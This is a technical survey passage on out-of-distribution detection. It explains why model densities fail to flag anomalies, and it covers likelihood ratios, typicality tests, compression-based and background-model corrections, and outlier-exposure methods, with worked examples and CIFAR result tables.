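| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 |

Two of the replacements fix the failure on some pairs of collections but introduce it on others. The gradient length detects house numbers well after training on CIFAR-10 but does far worse than chance when the two collections are swapped, and the ratio of denoising losses has a milder form of the same problem. A comparison limited to the well-known difficult pairs would miss this. The figures for the ratio may understate how well the original method performs, because Kamkari and colleagues had to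 adapt it to a different type of diffusion model.

Reconstruction error and the two-threshold method work in both directions. Neither has a clear lead, because the two-threshold figures assume the best choice of thresholds. Reconstruction error has a different advantage, since it compares images using a separate network already trained on other data. Part of its success may come from what that network learned about what matters in an image.

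Celebrity faces remain hard to detect with every score in the table when the model is trained on CIFAR-10. However, one density model, a normalized autoencoder, reached 0.887 on the same pair. Its designers built it for detection and gave up some quality in the images it generates.

The Diffusion Transformer reconstructs textures accurately, which suggests that reconstruction error would fail on them too. The method assumes that a model restores unfamiliar images badly, but a model that has learned to continue any regular pattern will restore many of them well.

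## Would a perfect model of the training data be enough?

Estimation error explains at least part of the failure of the models that gave house numbers a higher density than photographs, so detection might work without that error. To test this, suppose we know the training density p(x) exactly for every input.

A perfect model of the training data is enough if the source of that data could never produce the anomalies, as Zhang and colleagues assume for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The anomalies then have zero density, so a detector that flags zero-density inputs makes no mistakes.

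Other anomalies are harder to detect. The training data and the anomalies may come from overlapping sources, so that the training source could also have produced some of the anomalies. Or the anomalies may fall in a region that holds almost none of the training probability but is so small that the density there is still high. In both cases the detector has to compare densities above zero, and it can make mistakes even when those densities are exact.

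### An exact density can rank inputs backwards

The narrow normal distribution that Zhang and Wischik use as an example shows how badly this can go. Training inputs and anomalies both have mean 0, but their variances are 1 and 0.01. The training density ranks inputs by how close they are to 0. Its AUROC is the chance that a random training input X lies closer to 0 than a random anomaly Y:

AUROC = P(|X| < |Y|) = (2/π) · arctan(0.1) ≈ 0.063

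The arctangent appears because the ratio of two independent normal variables with mean 0 follows a Cauchy distribution. More data or a larger network could not improve the result here, because the density is already exact.

Ranking inputs by their distance from 0 instead would give an AUROC of 0.937. But if the anomalies had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.1, the two AUROCs would swap, making density the better score. The training data are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which way to rank the inputs.

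Zhang and Wischik conclude that p(x) is suitable for finding outliers but not for deciding which of two distributions an input came from. (Their formula for the average log density has the wrong sign on the constant ½ log 2π, but this does not affect the comparison.)

### Density depends on the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes with how we measure the input. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles whose sides are equally likely to have any length from 1 to 3 centimetres. The density of the side length is 0.5 throughout that range, so no tile is more unusual than another. For the same tiles, the density of the area is 0.25 for the smallest and 0.083 for the largest, because a small change in side length changes the area of a large tile more than that of a small one. By area, the largest tiles therefore seem three times as unusual as the smallest.

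An invertible map f changes the density from p(x) at x to p(x)/|det ∂f/∂x| at f(x), by the change-of-variables formula that normalizing flows use. The density falls where f spreads inputs apart and rises where it brings them together.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general objection. They propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector should give the same result after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates, because the input x is only one arbitrary representation of an object. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after encryption, and an ideal classifier could learn the right label from either version. Likewise, whether the photograph is an anomaly should not depend on how it is encoded.

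Density violates this principle, and one choice of coordinates makes it useless for detecting anomalies. Suppose we replace each input x with F(x), the share of training inputs below x. For the standard normal distribution, 0 becomes 0.5 and 1 becomes 0.84. The slope of F at x is p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x), or 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. About two thirds of the anomalies from the narrow distribution now fall between 0.46 and 0.54. Someone who knew to check that range could recognise them as well as before, but the density is the same for every input, so its AUROC is 0.5.

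A similar map exists in many dimensions if the density is positive throughout a convex region. It replaces each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it, and the result is uniform on a cube. An exact autoregressive model, which predicts each value from the earlier ones, would be enough to build the map. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to alter a single dimension so that the density in the new coordinates matches almost any chosen ranking.

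This argument, which Le Lan and Dinh make for continuous inputs, only partly applies to digital images. Pixel values are whole numbers, so each image has a probability instead of a density, and an invertible change of format doesn't change that probability. However, probabilities depend on how finely the model divides the inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that distinguishes breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so any dog seems more foreign than any cat. A model that distinguishes only dogs from cats would be better at detecting other species, although it describes the data in less detail.

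One can also object that there are better reasons to use some coordinates than others. Pixel values record the light that reached the camera, whereas an encrypted file resembles random noise, so nobody would look for anomalies in it. Le Lan and Dinh accept that a good representation helps, but argue that its influence should vanish with unlimited data, as it does for a classifier.

The analogy with classifiers is imperfect because more training data give a classifier more labels, which determine the right answer in any coordinates, but give a detector no examples of anomalies. The detector therefore needs some other source of information about anomalies, and a sensible choice of coordinates can provide it. This reply is compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's recommendation that researchers state such assumptions explicitly.

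### What the best possible score would be

If q(x), the density of the anomalies, is also known, the best score is the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x), by the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). Flagging a small region of volume v around x adds p(x)·v to the false alarm rate and q(x)·v to the share of anomalies caught. To catch the most anomalies within a fixed false alarm rate, the system should therefore flag the regions with the lowest ratio first.

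The proof takes only a few steps. Let A be the set of inputs whose ratio is below some threshold t, and let R be any other set that causes no more false alarms than A. Inputs in both sets make no difference to the comparison. In the part of A outside R, q(x) is greater than p(x)/t, while in the part of R outside A it is at most p(x)/t. Writing P and Q for the total probability of a set under the two sources,

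Q(A) − Q(R) ≥ [P(A) − P(R)] / t ≥ 0

So flagging A catches at least as many anomalies as flagging R. The same argument applies at every threshold, which means no other score has a higher AUROC against these anomalies.

The ratio also gives the probability that an input is OOD. If a share α of all inputs are anomalies, then

P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · p(x)/q(x))

If 1% of inputs are anomalies, an input is as likely to be OOD as familiar when its density under q is 99 times its density under p. Changing α changes these probabilities but not the ranking of inputs. Li and colleagues point out that the ratio does not depend on the coordinates. Changing coordinates divides p and q by the same factor, which cancels, so the ratio satisfies Le Lan and Dinh's principle.

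For the narrow normal distribution, the logarithm of the ratio is 49.5x² plus a constant. The best score therefore rises with distance from 0, and no detector can exceed the AUROC of 0.937 given above.

### Density as a bet on uniform anomalies

If q(x) is the same for every input, the likelihood ratio ranks inputs exactly as p(x) does, so density is the best possible score. Bishop relied on this in 1994 when he assumed that novel inputs are spread evenly over a large region. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) extends his result from a single decision threshold to the whole ROC curve.

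For images, evenly spread anomalies look like television static. A source that spreads its probability evenly over all possible images picks each pixel at random, independently of its neighbours, and would practically never produce a house number. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the connection precise. They consider an ideal classifier trained to separate familiar images from uniform noise, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1 so that the noise has density 1. If there are λ noise images for every familiar one, the classifier gives an image x the probability

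p(x) / (p(x) + λ)

of being familiar. This rises whenever p(x) rises, so the classifier and the density rank every pair of images in the same order. Bitterwolf and colleagues see this as a reason for the poor results of density on images. One would not expect a classifier that separates photographs of animals from static to be much use for recognising photographs of other things.

The equivalence holds for exact densities and ideal classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that real models may approach this ideal extremely slowly and may have biases. The equivalence therefore cannot explain every failure of a trained model, but it shows that even a perfect model would be designed to detect the wrong anomalies.

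Uniform anomalies are sufficient for density to be the best score, but they are not necessary. As Järve and colleagues show, the likelihood ratio has to be a function of p(x) alone, so any two inputs with the same training density must also have the same density under q. The ratio must also rise with p(x). Suppose the training inputs are standard normal and the anomalies come half from a normal distribution with mean 2 and half from one with mean −2, both with variance 1. The ratio is then

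p(x)/q(x) = e² / cosh(2x)

where cosh(2x) is the average of e²ˣ and e⁻²ˣ. This ratio falls steadily as x moves away from 0 in either direction, just as the training density does. Density is therefore the best score here, although the anomalies are far from uniform.

The same reasoning explains why coordinates matter so much. An input's density in new coordinates f(x) is p(x)/|det ∂f/∂x|. This is a likelihood ratio with |det ∂f/∂x| in place of q(x), up to a constant, so choosing coordinates amounts to choosing where to expect anomalies. For example, the map from x to F(x) has slope p(x), so every input has the same density in the new coordinates. That is the right score for anomalies with the same distribution as the training data, because no detector could distinguish them from training data.

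Järve and colleagues conjecture that one can always find coordinates in which the anomalies are uniformly distributed. Le Lan and Dinh's construction supports this conjecture if the anomaly density q is positive throughout a convex region that contains the training inputs, because the map to a uniform cube can use q instead of the training density p. The density of the training data in the new coordinates is then exactly p(x)/q(x). But building this map requires knowing q, so it is no easier than computing the ratio directly. In practice, researchers either substitute an assumed distribution for q or hope, as Järve and colleagues do, that a classifier's features are suitable coordinates.

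### No detector works against every anomaly

Zhang and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about which out-distributions q matter, no method is guaranteed to do better than chance.

For any detector that gives different scores to different inputs, there is a source of inputs against which it does worse than guessing. This source draws from the training distribution but discards every input that the detector scores below the median for familiar inputs. If higher scores mean more familiar, the detector has an AUROC of 0.25 against this source, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

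The inputs from such a source are ordinary training inputs, so a user may not care whether the detector flags them. But ruling them out already assumes something about the anomalies, and so does requiring that the training source could never have produced an anomaly. The theorem therefore does not show that detection is hopeless. *Understanding and Mitigating Failures in Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, 2024) lists what different methods assume. Density methods assume that anomalies have low density in the chosen coordinates, and likelihood ratios assume low density relative to a specified distribution. Anyone who uses another statistic has to justify the definition of an anomaly that it implies.

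Real detectors also have to learn the training distribution from a finite sample. Suppose one picture in 100,000 from that distribution shows a hairless cat. A training set of 50,000 pictures then has about a 61% chance of containing none. A detector trained on a set without any has no direct evidence about whether pictures of hairless cats are rare in the training distribution or come from another source.

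This is a problem in learning theory, which studies what an algorithm can guarantee as its training set grows. According to Järve and colleagues, Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for all cases from in-distribution data alone. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) revisits whether OOD detection can be learned.

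A detector can have guaranteed performance if we limit the kinds of anomalies it might face. Suppose every anomaly lies more than a known distance d from anything the training source can produce. A detector can then store the training inputs and flag any new input that is more than d from all of them. It will catch every anomaly, and its false alarm rate will approach zero as the training set grows, because a new input from the training source will almost always be within d of a stored one. For images, however, this could require an enormous number of examples, and nobody knows a value of d in pixel space that separates photographs of cats from photographs of foxes.

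### Typicality: flagging inputs that are too probable

Density can also fail when familiar inputs and anomalies hardly overlap, because the densest point of a distribution may be nothing like a typical sample. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, is densest at the origin, but nearly all its samples have lengths between 53 and 58. The squared length of a sample is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so its length is close to √3,072, or about 55.

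The density is nevertheless highest at the origin, where the length is 0. The log density there is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats (natural-log units) higher than at a typical sample, a factor of about 10⁶⁶⁷ in density. Yet the source would practically never produce a point near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. If a second source produced only such points, they would clearly be OOD, but a detector based on density would score them all as more familiar than the training data.

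In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suspected that images of house numbers were in a similar position under models of CIFAR-10. They proposed accepting inputs whose log density is close to the distribution's average and flagging those too far above or below it. Information theorists call the set of inputs within this range the typical set.

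The test examines a batch of M inputs together. It computes their average negative log density and compares it with the entropy H of the model, which is the value expected from the model's own samples:

| −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H | ≤ ε

If the gap is larger than ε, the test flags the whole batch. Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H by averaging over the training images, which worked better in practice than averaging over samples from the model. They then repeatedly drew batches of size M from held-out familiar images and set ε so that 99% of those batches had a gap no larger than ε.

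Testing inputs in batches helps because averages vary less than single values. With the narrow normal distribution, testing inputs one at a time for typicality gives an AUROC of about 0.78, compared with 0.063 for density and 0.937 for the best score. For a batch of 25 anomalies, the average negative log density is about 3.5 standard deviations from the value expected for familiar inputs, so the test would nearly always flag the batch.

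The table shows the share of OOD batches that the test flagged when it used Glow, one of the flows that had assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs. The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of familiar batches in these cases.

| Glow trained on | OOD batches from | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
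| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Unlike a density threshold, the typicality test could tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers whichever of the two the model was trained on. An ordinary t-test on the average log density did about as well in most of these cases, so the improvement seems to come from flagging densities far above the average as well as far below it, rather than from how Nalisnick and colleagues set ε.

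The test needs several inputs from the same source, which limits its use alongside a classifier. A stream-monitoring system, for example, has to decide about each insect separately. If a batch contains 24 familiar insects and one small stone, the stone may hardly change the average, and flagging the batch would not show which item was foreign.

The test also fails when the two sources have similar average log densities. For example, if the model is a standard normal distribution and a source produces only the values 1 and −1, every input has exactly the model's average log density, so a batch of any size would pass. Nalisnick and colleagues found comparable cases among images. A PixelCNN trained on clothing images assigned nearly the same range of likelihoods to NotMNIST images, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches even with 25 images per batch. With a Glow trained on celebrity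 faces, CIFAR-10 images had an average closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could have flagged the CIFAR-10 images without also flagging the new faces.

For the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, only about 20% of the batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images were flagged. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100. But the two datasets have different classes, so a more likely reason is that their photographs are similar enough to receive similar likelihoods.

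### Typical in what respect?

Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. In the example with 3,072 dimensions, the origin is atypical in length, because its length is 0 instead of about 55. But it is typical in the average of its coordinates, which for samples from this distribution is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.018. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has a typical length of 55.4, but the average of its coordinates is 55 standard deviations from 0.

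The formal definition of the typical set gives a reason to prefer length, since the log density of a standard normal distribution depends only on the vector's length. But Li and colleagues note that the definition relies on density, and therefore on the coordinates used to represent the data. The typicality test also fails under Le Lan and Dinh's map to a uniform cube, because every input then has exactly the average log density and every batch passes.

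The choice of measure made a large difference in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments. They compared their test with another reasonable test of typicality, which checks whether a flow's latent vectors have the length expected of a normal distribution. With the Glow model trained on clothing and batches of two images, the length test flagged 96% of NotMNIST batches, compared with 8% for their test. But even with batches of 25 images, the length test flagged none of the batches of handwritten digits, while their test flagged them all.

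Zhang instead objects that typicality is meant to correct a fault in the true density, and that this fault arises only if the training source could have produced the anomalies. If it could not, the typicality test must help by compensating for the model's estimation error. The batch results fit both explanations because they come from trained models, and nobody knows how far those models are from the true density.

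### Does a better fit give better detection?

If density were the right score, improving a model's fit to the training data should generally improve detection. Li and colleagues tested this with the model behind Mahalanobis distance, a mixture of one normal distribution per class with a shared covariance. They fitted it to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

They then moved the covariance gradually towards the identity matrix, which treats every direction in feature space alike. The likelihood of familiar images fell, as expected from a worse model, but the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD, the photographs of other classes, rose at every step. The change may have helped by reducing the weight on directions in which features vary least within classes. A fitted covariance gives these directions the most weight, but Ren and colleagues had found little useful signal in them.

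The RealNVP flows trained on celebrity faces also became worse detectors once their likelihoods rose past a certain point. Both experiments count against the assumption that a model with a higher likelihood is a better detector. They are weaker evidence about a perfect model, because each compares imperfect models on a single OOD dataset. For instance, features need not follow a mixture of normal distributions, so even the best-fitting mixture may be far from their true density.

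Li and colleagues also give an example in which the true density is available. Training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, anomalies follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. The model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ. It fits the training data perfectly when μ is 0, but the AUROC is higher when μ is negative and approaches its maximum as μ goes to minus infinity.

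The likelihood ratio explains this result. Its logarithm is 2 − 2x, so the best score increases as x decreases. A model with μ = 0 ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so it wrongly gives low scores to familiar inputs at −2 or −3. Its AUROC is Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))², or 0.855, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. As μ moves to the left, the model's ranking approaches the best one, and its AUROC approaches Φ(√2), or 0.921.

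The table adds a case that Li and colleagues do not consider, in which the anomalies have a mean of −2 instead of 2. The loss of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model, which equals μ²/2.

| Model mean μ | Loss of fit (nats) | AUROC, anomalies around 2 | AUROC, anomalies around −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.921 | 0.145 |
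| Towards −∞ | Unlimited | 0.921 | 0.079 |

With its mean moved to −1, the model detects anomalies on the right almost as well as possible, but detects those on the left no better than chance. If half the anomalies came from each side, this model's AUROC would be 0.71, while the true density would achieve the best possible score, 0.855. The distorted model does better in the original example only because whoever moved its mean knew where the anomalies were and moved it away from them.

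## What can stand in for the anomalies a detector has never seen?

Moving the model's mean to −1 helped in that example only because someone knew that the anomalies lay around 2. Usually nobody knows, so the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) lacks q(x), the density of the anomalies. Researchers fill the gap with a stand-in out-distribution, which they assume or sample in place of the unknown one. Zhang and Wischik call it an "OOD proxy", although it has nothing to do with the proxy signals computed from a classifier. They show that several detectors with quite different motivations are all likelihood ratios and differ mainly in the stand-in. Each ranks inputs by

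log p(x) − log q(x)

where q is now the density under the stand-in.

| Stand-in | Where q(x) comes from | What should cancel | Anomalies it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | A constant | Nothing | Simple images, such as house numbers |
| Perturbed training images | A second model, trained on images with some pixels replaced at random | Background | Images with large plain areas |
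| Compressed files | The length of the image's compressed file | Simplicity | New classes in similar photographs |
| Local texture | A model limited to small neighbourhoods | Short-range patterns | Images that are unusual only in texture |
| General images | A model of a large mixed collection | What most images share | Kinds of image missing from the collection |
| Real outliers | A classifier trained to recognise them | Whatever the outliers share with the training data | Anomalies unlike the chosen outliers |

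If densities were exact, any stand-in distribution that could produce the anomalies would catch those with zero density under the training distribution. But trained models do not give exact zeros. Subtracting the stand-in model's log density, log q(x), from the log density given by the model of the training data helps if both models make the same mistakes, because the mistakes then cancel.

### Perturbed training images

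Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied classifiers that identify bacteria from DNA. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria, so these classifiers will often receive DNA from species that nobody has catalogued. They fitted an autoregressive model to sequences from known bacteria, but its likelihood separated these from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of letters in a sequence that are G or C. GC-content varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, so an unknown species can receive a high likelihood because of its GC-content alone.

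Their remedy treats every input as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, and assumes that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S). They train a second model of the same design on perturbed inputs, typically replacing 10% to 20% of the letters or pixel values with random others. This should destroy the distinctive patterns but keep the overall statistics. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels:

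log p(x) − log q(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log q(x_S)

Suppose a picture of a coat has 300 background pixels and 484 other pixels, while a picture of a handwritten digit has 650 and 134. Each background pixel lowers the log probability by 0.1 nats under both models. Each of the other pixels lowers it by 2 nats for the coat and 3.5 for the digit under the main model, and by 3 nats for either picture under the background model.

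| Image | log p(x) | log q(x) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | −998 | −1,482 | 484 |
| Digit | −534 | −467 | −67 |

A model trained on clothing gives the digit a higher likelihood than the coat because most of the digit image is easy-to-predict background, but the ratio ranks the coat higher.

The cancellation is only approximate, because random replacement also puts specks in the background, and a model trained on speckled pictures will predict plain areas less well. If it lost 0.3 nats on each background pixel instead of 0.1, the digit's score would rise by 130 and the coat's by only 60. In this example the ranking stays the same, but images with large plain areas gain an advantage unrelated to their content.

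Ren and colleagues reported that the ratio did much better than the likelihood on images and outperformed existing methods on the bacteria. They reported an AUROC of 0.931 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the models with the published code and settings, they got 0.126, not far above the likelihood's 0.071. Over seven image collections, leaving out pure static, the ratio raised the average AUROC only from 0.57 to 0.60.

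One failed replication does not show which figure is typical, but a method that can give either is hard to rely on. The replacement rate also needs tuning. Ren and colleagues chose it using a second OOD dataset, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs for the test on house numbers. They say that simulated anomalies can be used instead.

### Compressed file length

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) replaced the second model with an ordinary file compressor. They had noticed that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to visually simpler datasets. Images of one colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by characters and clothing on black backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest.

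To isolate the effect, they took images of noise and averaged the pixels within blocks of increasing size, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew, although none of the images depicted an object. Across all their datasets, the correlation between the likelihood and the size of the compressed file was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10, so the likelihood largely measured how well an image compresses.

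File length can serve as a likelihood because a compressor can shorten some images only by lengthening others. Let ℓ(x) be the number of bits in the compressed file. If a decoder can tell where each file ends, the sum of 2^−ℓ(x) over all images is at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). So q(x) = 2^−ℓ(x) is a probability distribution, apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking. An image with a file one bit longer is half as probable. The log-likelihood ratio, in bits, is then

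log₂ p(x) − log₂ q(x) = log₂ p(x) + ℓ(x)

Dividing by the number of pixel values gives the compressor's bits per dimension minus the model's. The score is thus the saving from using the trained model in place of the compressor. (Serrà and colleagues reverse the sign, so that higher means stranger.)

Glow needed 3.464 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for images of house numbers. If a compressor needed 4.4 and 2.8, Glow would save about 0.94 and 0.41 bits per dimension. Scored by these savings, the CIFAR-10 images would rank higher despite their lower likelihood.

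Serrà and colleagues suggest zero as a possible threshold, because a score below zero means the compressor encodes the image better than the model does. In this example, that threshold would not flag the house numbers. It works only if the trained model does worse than a general compressor on unfamiliar images, and a flow that has learned to predict pixels from their neighbours may do at least as well.

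The method needs no extra training, and the only setting to choose is the compressor. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

| Compared with CIFAR-10 training images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, complexity score | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
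| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction almost eliminates the failure on simple images but does little for photographs of other classes. The last row gives results for new CIFAR-10 images, which come from the same source as the training images. A detector should get 0.5 on them, but the complexity score with Glow gets 0.618. Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the images the model had trained on, so part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 probably reflects overfitting. PixelCNN++ overfitted less, and its score on CIFAR-100 was hardly better than guessing.

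*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies the same idea to diffusion models. It finds that an image's complexity strongly affects the part of the likelihood bound that comes from low noise levels, and proposes a complexity-corrected ratio. This method performed comparably to the best detectors then built on generative models.

### Local texture and images in general

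The flows had learned mainly to predict pixels from their neighbours, so an obvious step is to model that skill separately and subtract it. Zhang and Wischik describe a method of this kind, which Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh proposed in 2021. They train a second model on the same training images but limit it to a small patch around each pixel. Such local models give unfamiliar images about the same likelihood as full models do, which suggests that short-range patterns are common to familiar and unfamiliar images. If the density factors into a local and a non-local part, dividing by the local model leaves the non-local part:

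p(x) / p_local(x) ∝ p_nonlocal(x)

The ratio should then depend on how the patches fit together, for example on whether patches of fur form a cat. An image with familiar shapes but unfamiliar textures should be harder to detect, because both models would give it a low density and the two would cancel in the ratio.

Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) instead trained the second model on a large collection of general images. Features that all photographs share, such as smooth surfaces and sharp edges, should then cancel out, leaving only those particular to the training data.

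A general collection will usually contain some familiar images as well, which might seem to spoil the comparison. In theory it does not. If a share π of the collection comes from the training distribution and the rest has density q, the ratio becomes

p(x) / [π p(x) + (1 − π) q(x)] = 1 / [π + (1 − π) q(x)/p(x)]

This score rises whenever p(x)/q(x) rises, so the ranking stays the same. But contamination shrinks the differences between scores, so errors in either model can more easily reverse the order of two inputs.

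Outliers can also be used to correct the first model. Zhang and Wischik describe how Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a density model on pairs of one familiar image and one outlier. The loss is positive until the log density of the familiar image exceeds that of the outlier by at least the number of pixels. The detector still uses a single density, but that density now depends on the outliers as well.

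### Even an entropy score implies an out-distribution

A detector that uses a classifier's entropy seems to involve no out-distribution at all. Zhang and Wischik show that it can be written as a likelihood ratio too. If H(x) is the entropy of the class probabilities, let the stand-in be

q(x) ∝ e^H(x) · p(x)

Then p(x)/q(x) is proportional to e^−H(x), which ranks inputs exactly as negative entropy does.

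They know of no work on what this distribution looks like, but the formula gives a fair idea. With ten classes, e^H(x) is 1 when the classifier is certain and 10 when it divides its probability evenly. The stand-in therefore produces the same images as the training source, but with the ambiguous ones up to ten times as frequent relative to the clear ones. For a classifier of cats and dogs, it would contain more pictures of the two animals together than the training data does, and no aeroplanes. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that detectors using confidence scores confuse crowded familiar photographs with foreign ones.

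The formula describes anomalies for which a given score would be the best possible one. For entropy, these are not the anomalies that most people have in mind. The formula does not justify the entropy score, because the same construction works for any score s(x), with q(x) ∝ e^−s(x) · p(x), provided that the total is finite. The implied stand-in is also not unique, since replacing H(x) with 5H(x) changes q but not the ranking.

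### Four ways to train on outliers

With a collection of real outliers, one can train a classifier to recognise outliers without estimating densities. Four methods do this, and Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each would learn with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Their results can be described with two quantities, r and m. The probability that the input came from the training distribution rather than from the outliers is r, and the probability of the top class, assuming the input came from the training distribution, is m.

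**A binary discriminator** learns only to separate training images from outliers. Its ideal output is

r = p(x) / [p(x) + λq(x)]

where λ is the weight of the outliers relative to the training images. This ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does.

**A background class** is an extra class for outliers, added to a classifier's K ordinary classes. One score is r, the probability that the input is in-distribution, which equals 1 minus the probability of the extra class. Another is the highest probability among the K ordinary classes, which equals r · m, where m is the highest class probability given that the input is in-distribution.

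**Outlier exposure**, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, keeps the K classes and trains the network to be undecided about outliers. Its loss for a labelled training image (x, y) and an outlier x′ is

−log f_y(x) − (α/K) Σ log f_k(x′)

where f_k is the probability that the network gives to class k and α sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when every class gets 1/K. At a point x that could have come from either source, the network has two targets, the true class probabilities with weight r and an even split with weight 1 − r. The best compromise is their weighted average:

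f_k(x) = r · p(k|x) + (1 − r)/K

The top probability, which serves as the score, is therefore r(m − 1/K) + 1/K.

**Energy fine-tuning**, from Liu and colleagues, adds a penalty on the energy score to the usual classification loss. It penalizes training images that score below a threshold a and outliers that score above a lower threshold b, in proportion to the square of the gap. The ideal score is ra + (1 − r)b, which rises with r and so ranks inputs in the same order as the discriminator. The penalty need not interfere with classification, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the class probabilities.

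### Which scores agree with the discriminator?

So three of the scores are equivalent in the ideal case: the discriminator's output, the energy score after fine-tuning, and 1 minus the probability of the background class. If the anomalies come from the same distribution as the training outliers, no score can outperform these three. The other two scores also depend on m, so they can rank inputs differently. The table gives three inputs to a classifier with ten classes.

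| Input | r | m | Discriminator, r | Background class, r · m | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Input A is 90% likely to be in-distribution, but the classifier gives two classes about equal probability. Input B is only 50% likely to be in-distribution, but if it is, it clearly belongs to one class. Outlier exposure scores B higher, at 0.55 compared with 0.46 for A. Although the method was trained on examples of outliers, its score still mixes uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about whether the input is in-distribution. Unlike the background class, outlier exposure also scores C above A, because subtracting 1/K from m gives the classifier's certainty more influence.

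Bitterwolf and colleagues construct a case in which outlier exposure fails. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. Half the photographs show the side that is the same in every country, so the best prediction for them is an even split across countries. The outliers are poker chips, and outlier exposure trains the classifier to predict an even split for them too. With ten countries, a coin's common side and a poker chip both score 0.1, so no threshold can separate them. A discriminator can separate them because it scores the coin near 1 and the chip near 0. The background-class score r · m can too, since it is 0.1 for the coin and 0 for the chip.

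### How the methods compare on CIFAR

To test whether these differences matter in practice, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the same type of network. The outliers came from OpenImages, a collection of nearly nine million varied photographs, which they shrank to CIFAR size. They trained the discriminator and the classifier as one network with shared inner layers. The table gives the FPR@95 in percent, both averaged over collections that the networks had not trained on and for the other CIFAR collection alone.

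| Method | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, top probability | 53.0 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 80.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 15.2 | 54.1 | 35.0 | 84.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.6 | 65.6 | 35.9 | 92.8 |
| Background class, r | 18.8 | 72.0 | 31.1 | 93.9 |
| Background class, r · m | 16.5 | 55.2 | 33.3 | 84.5 |
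| Discriminator, r | 19.6 | 77.5 | 31.9 | 95.3 |
| Discriminator and classifier, r · m | 16.0 | 58.8 | 33.0 | 82.7 |

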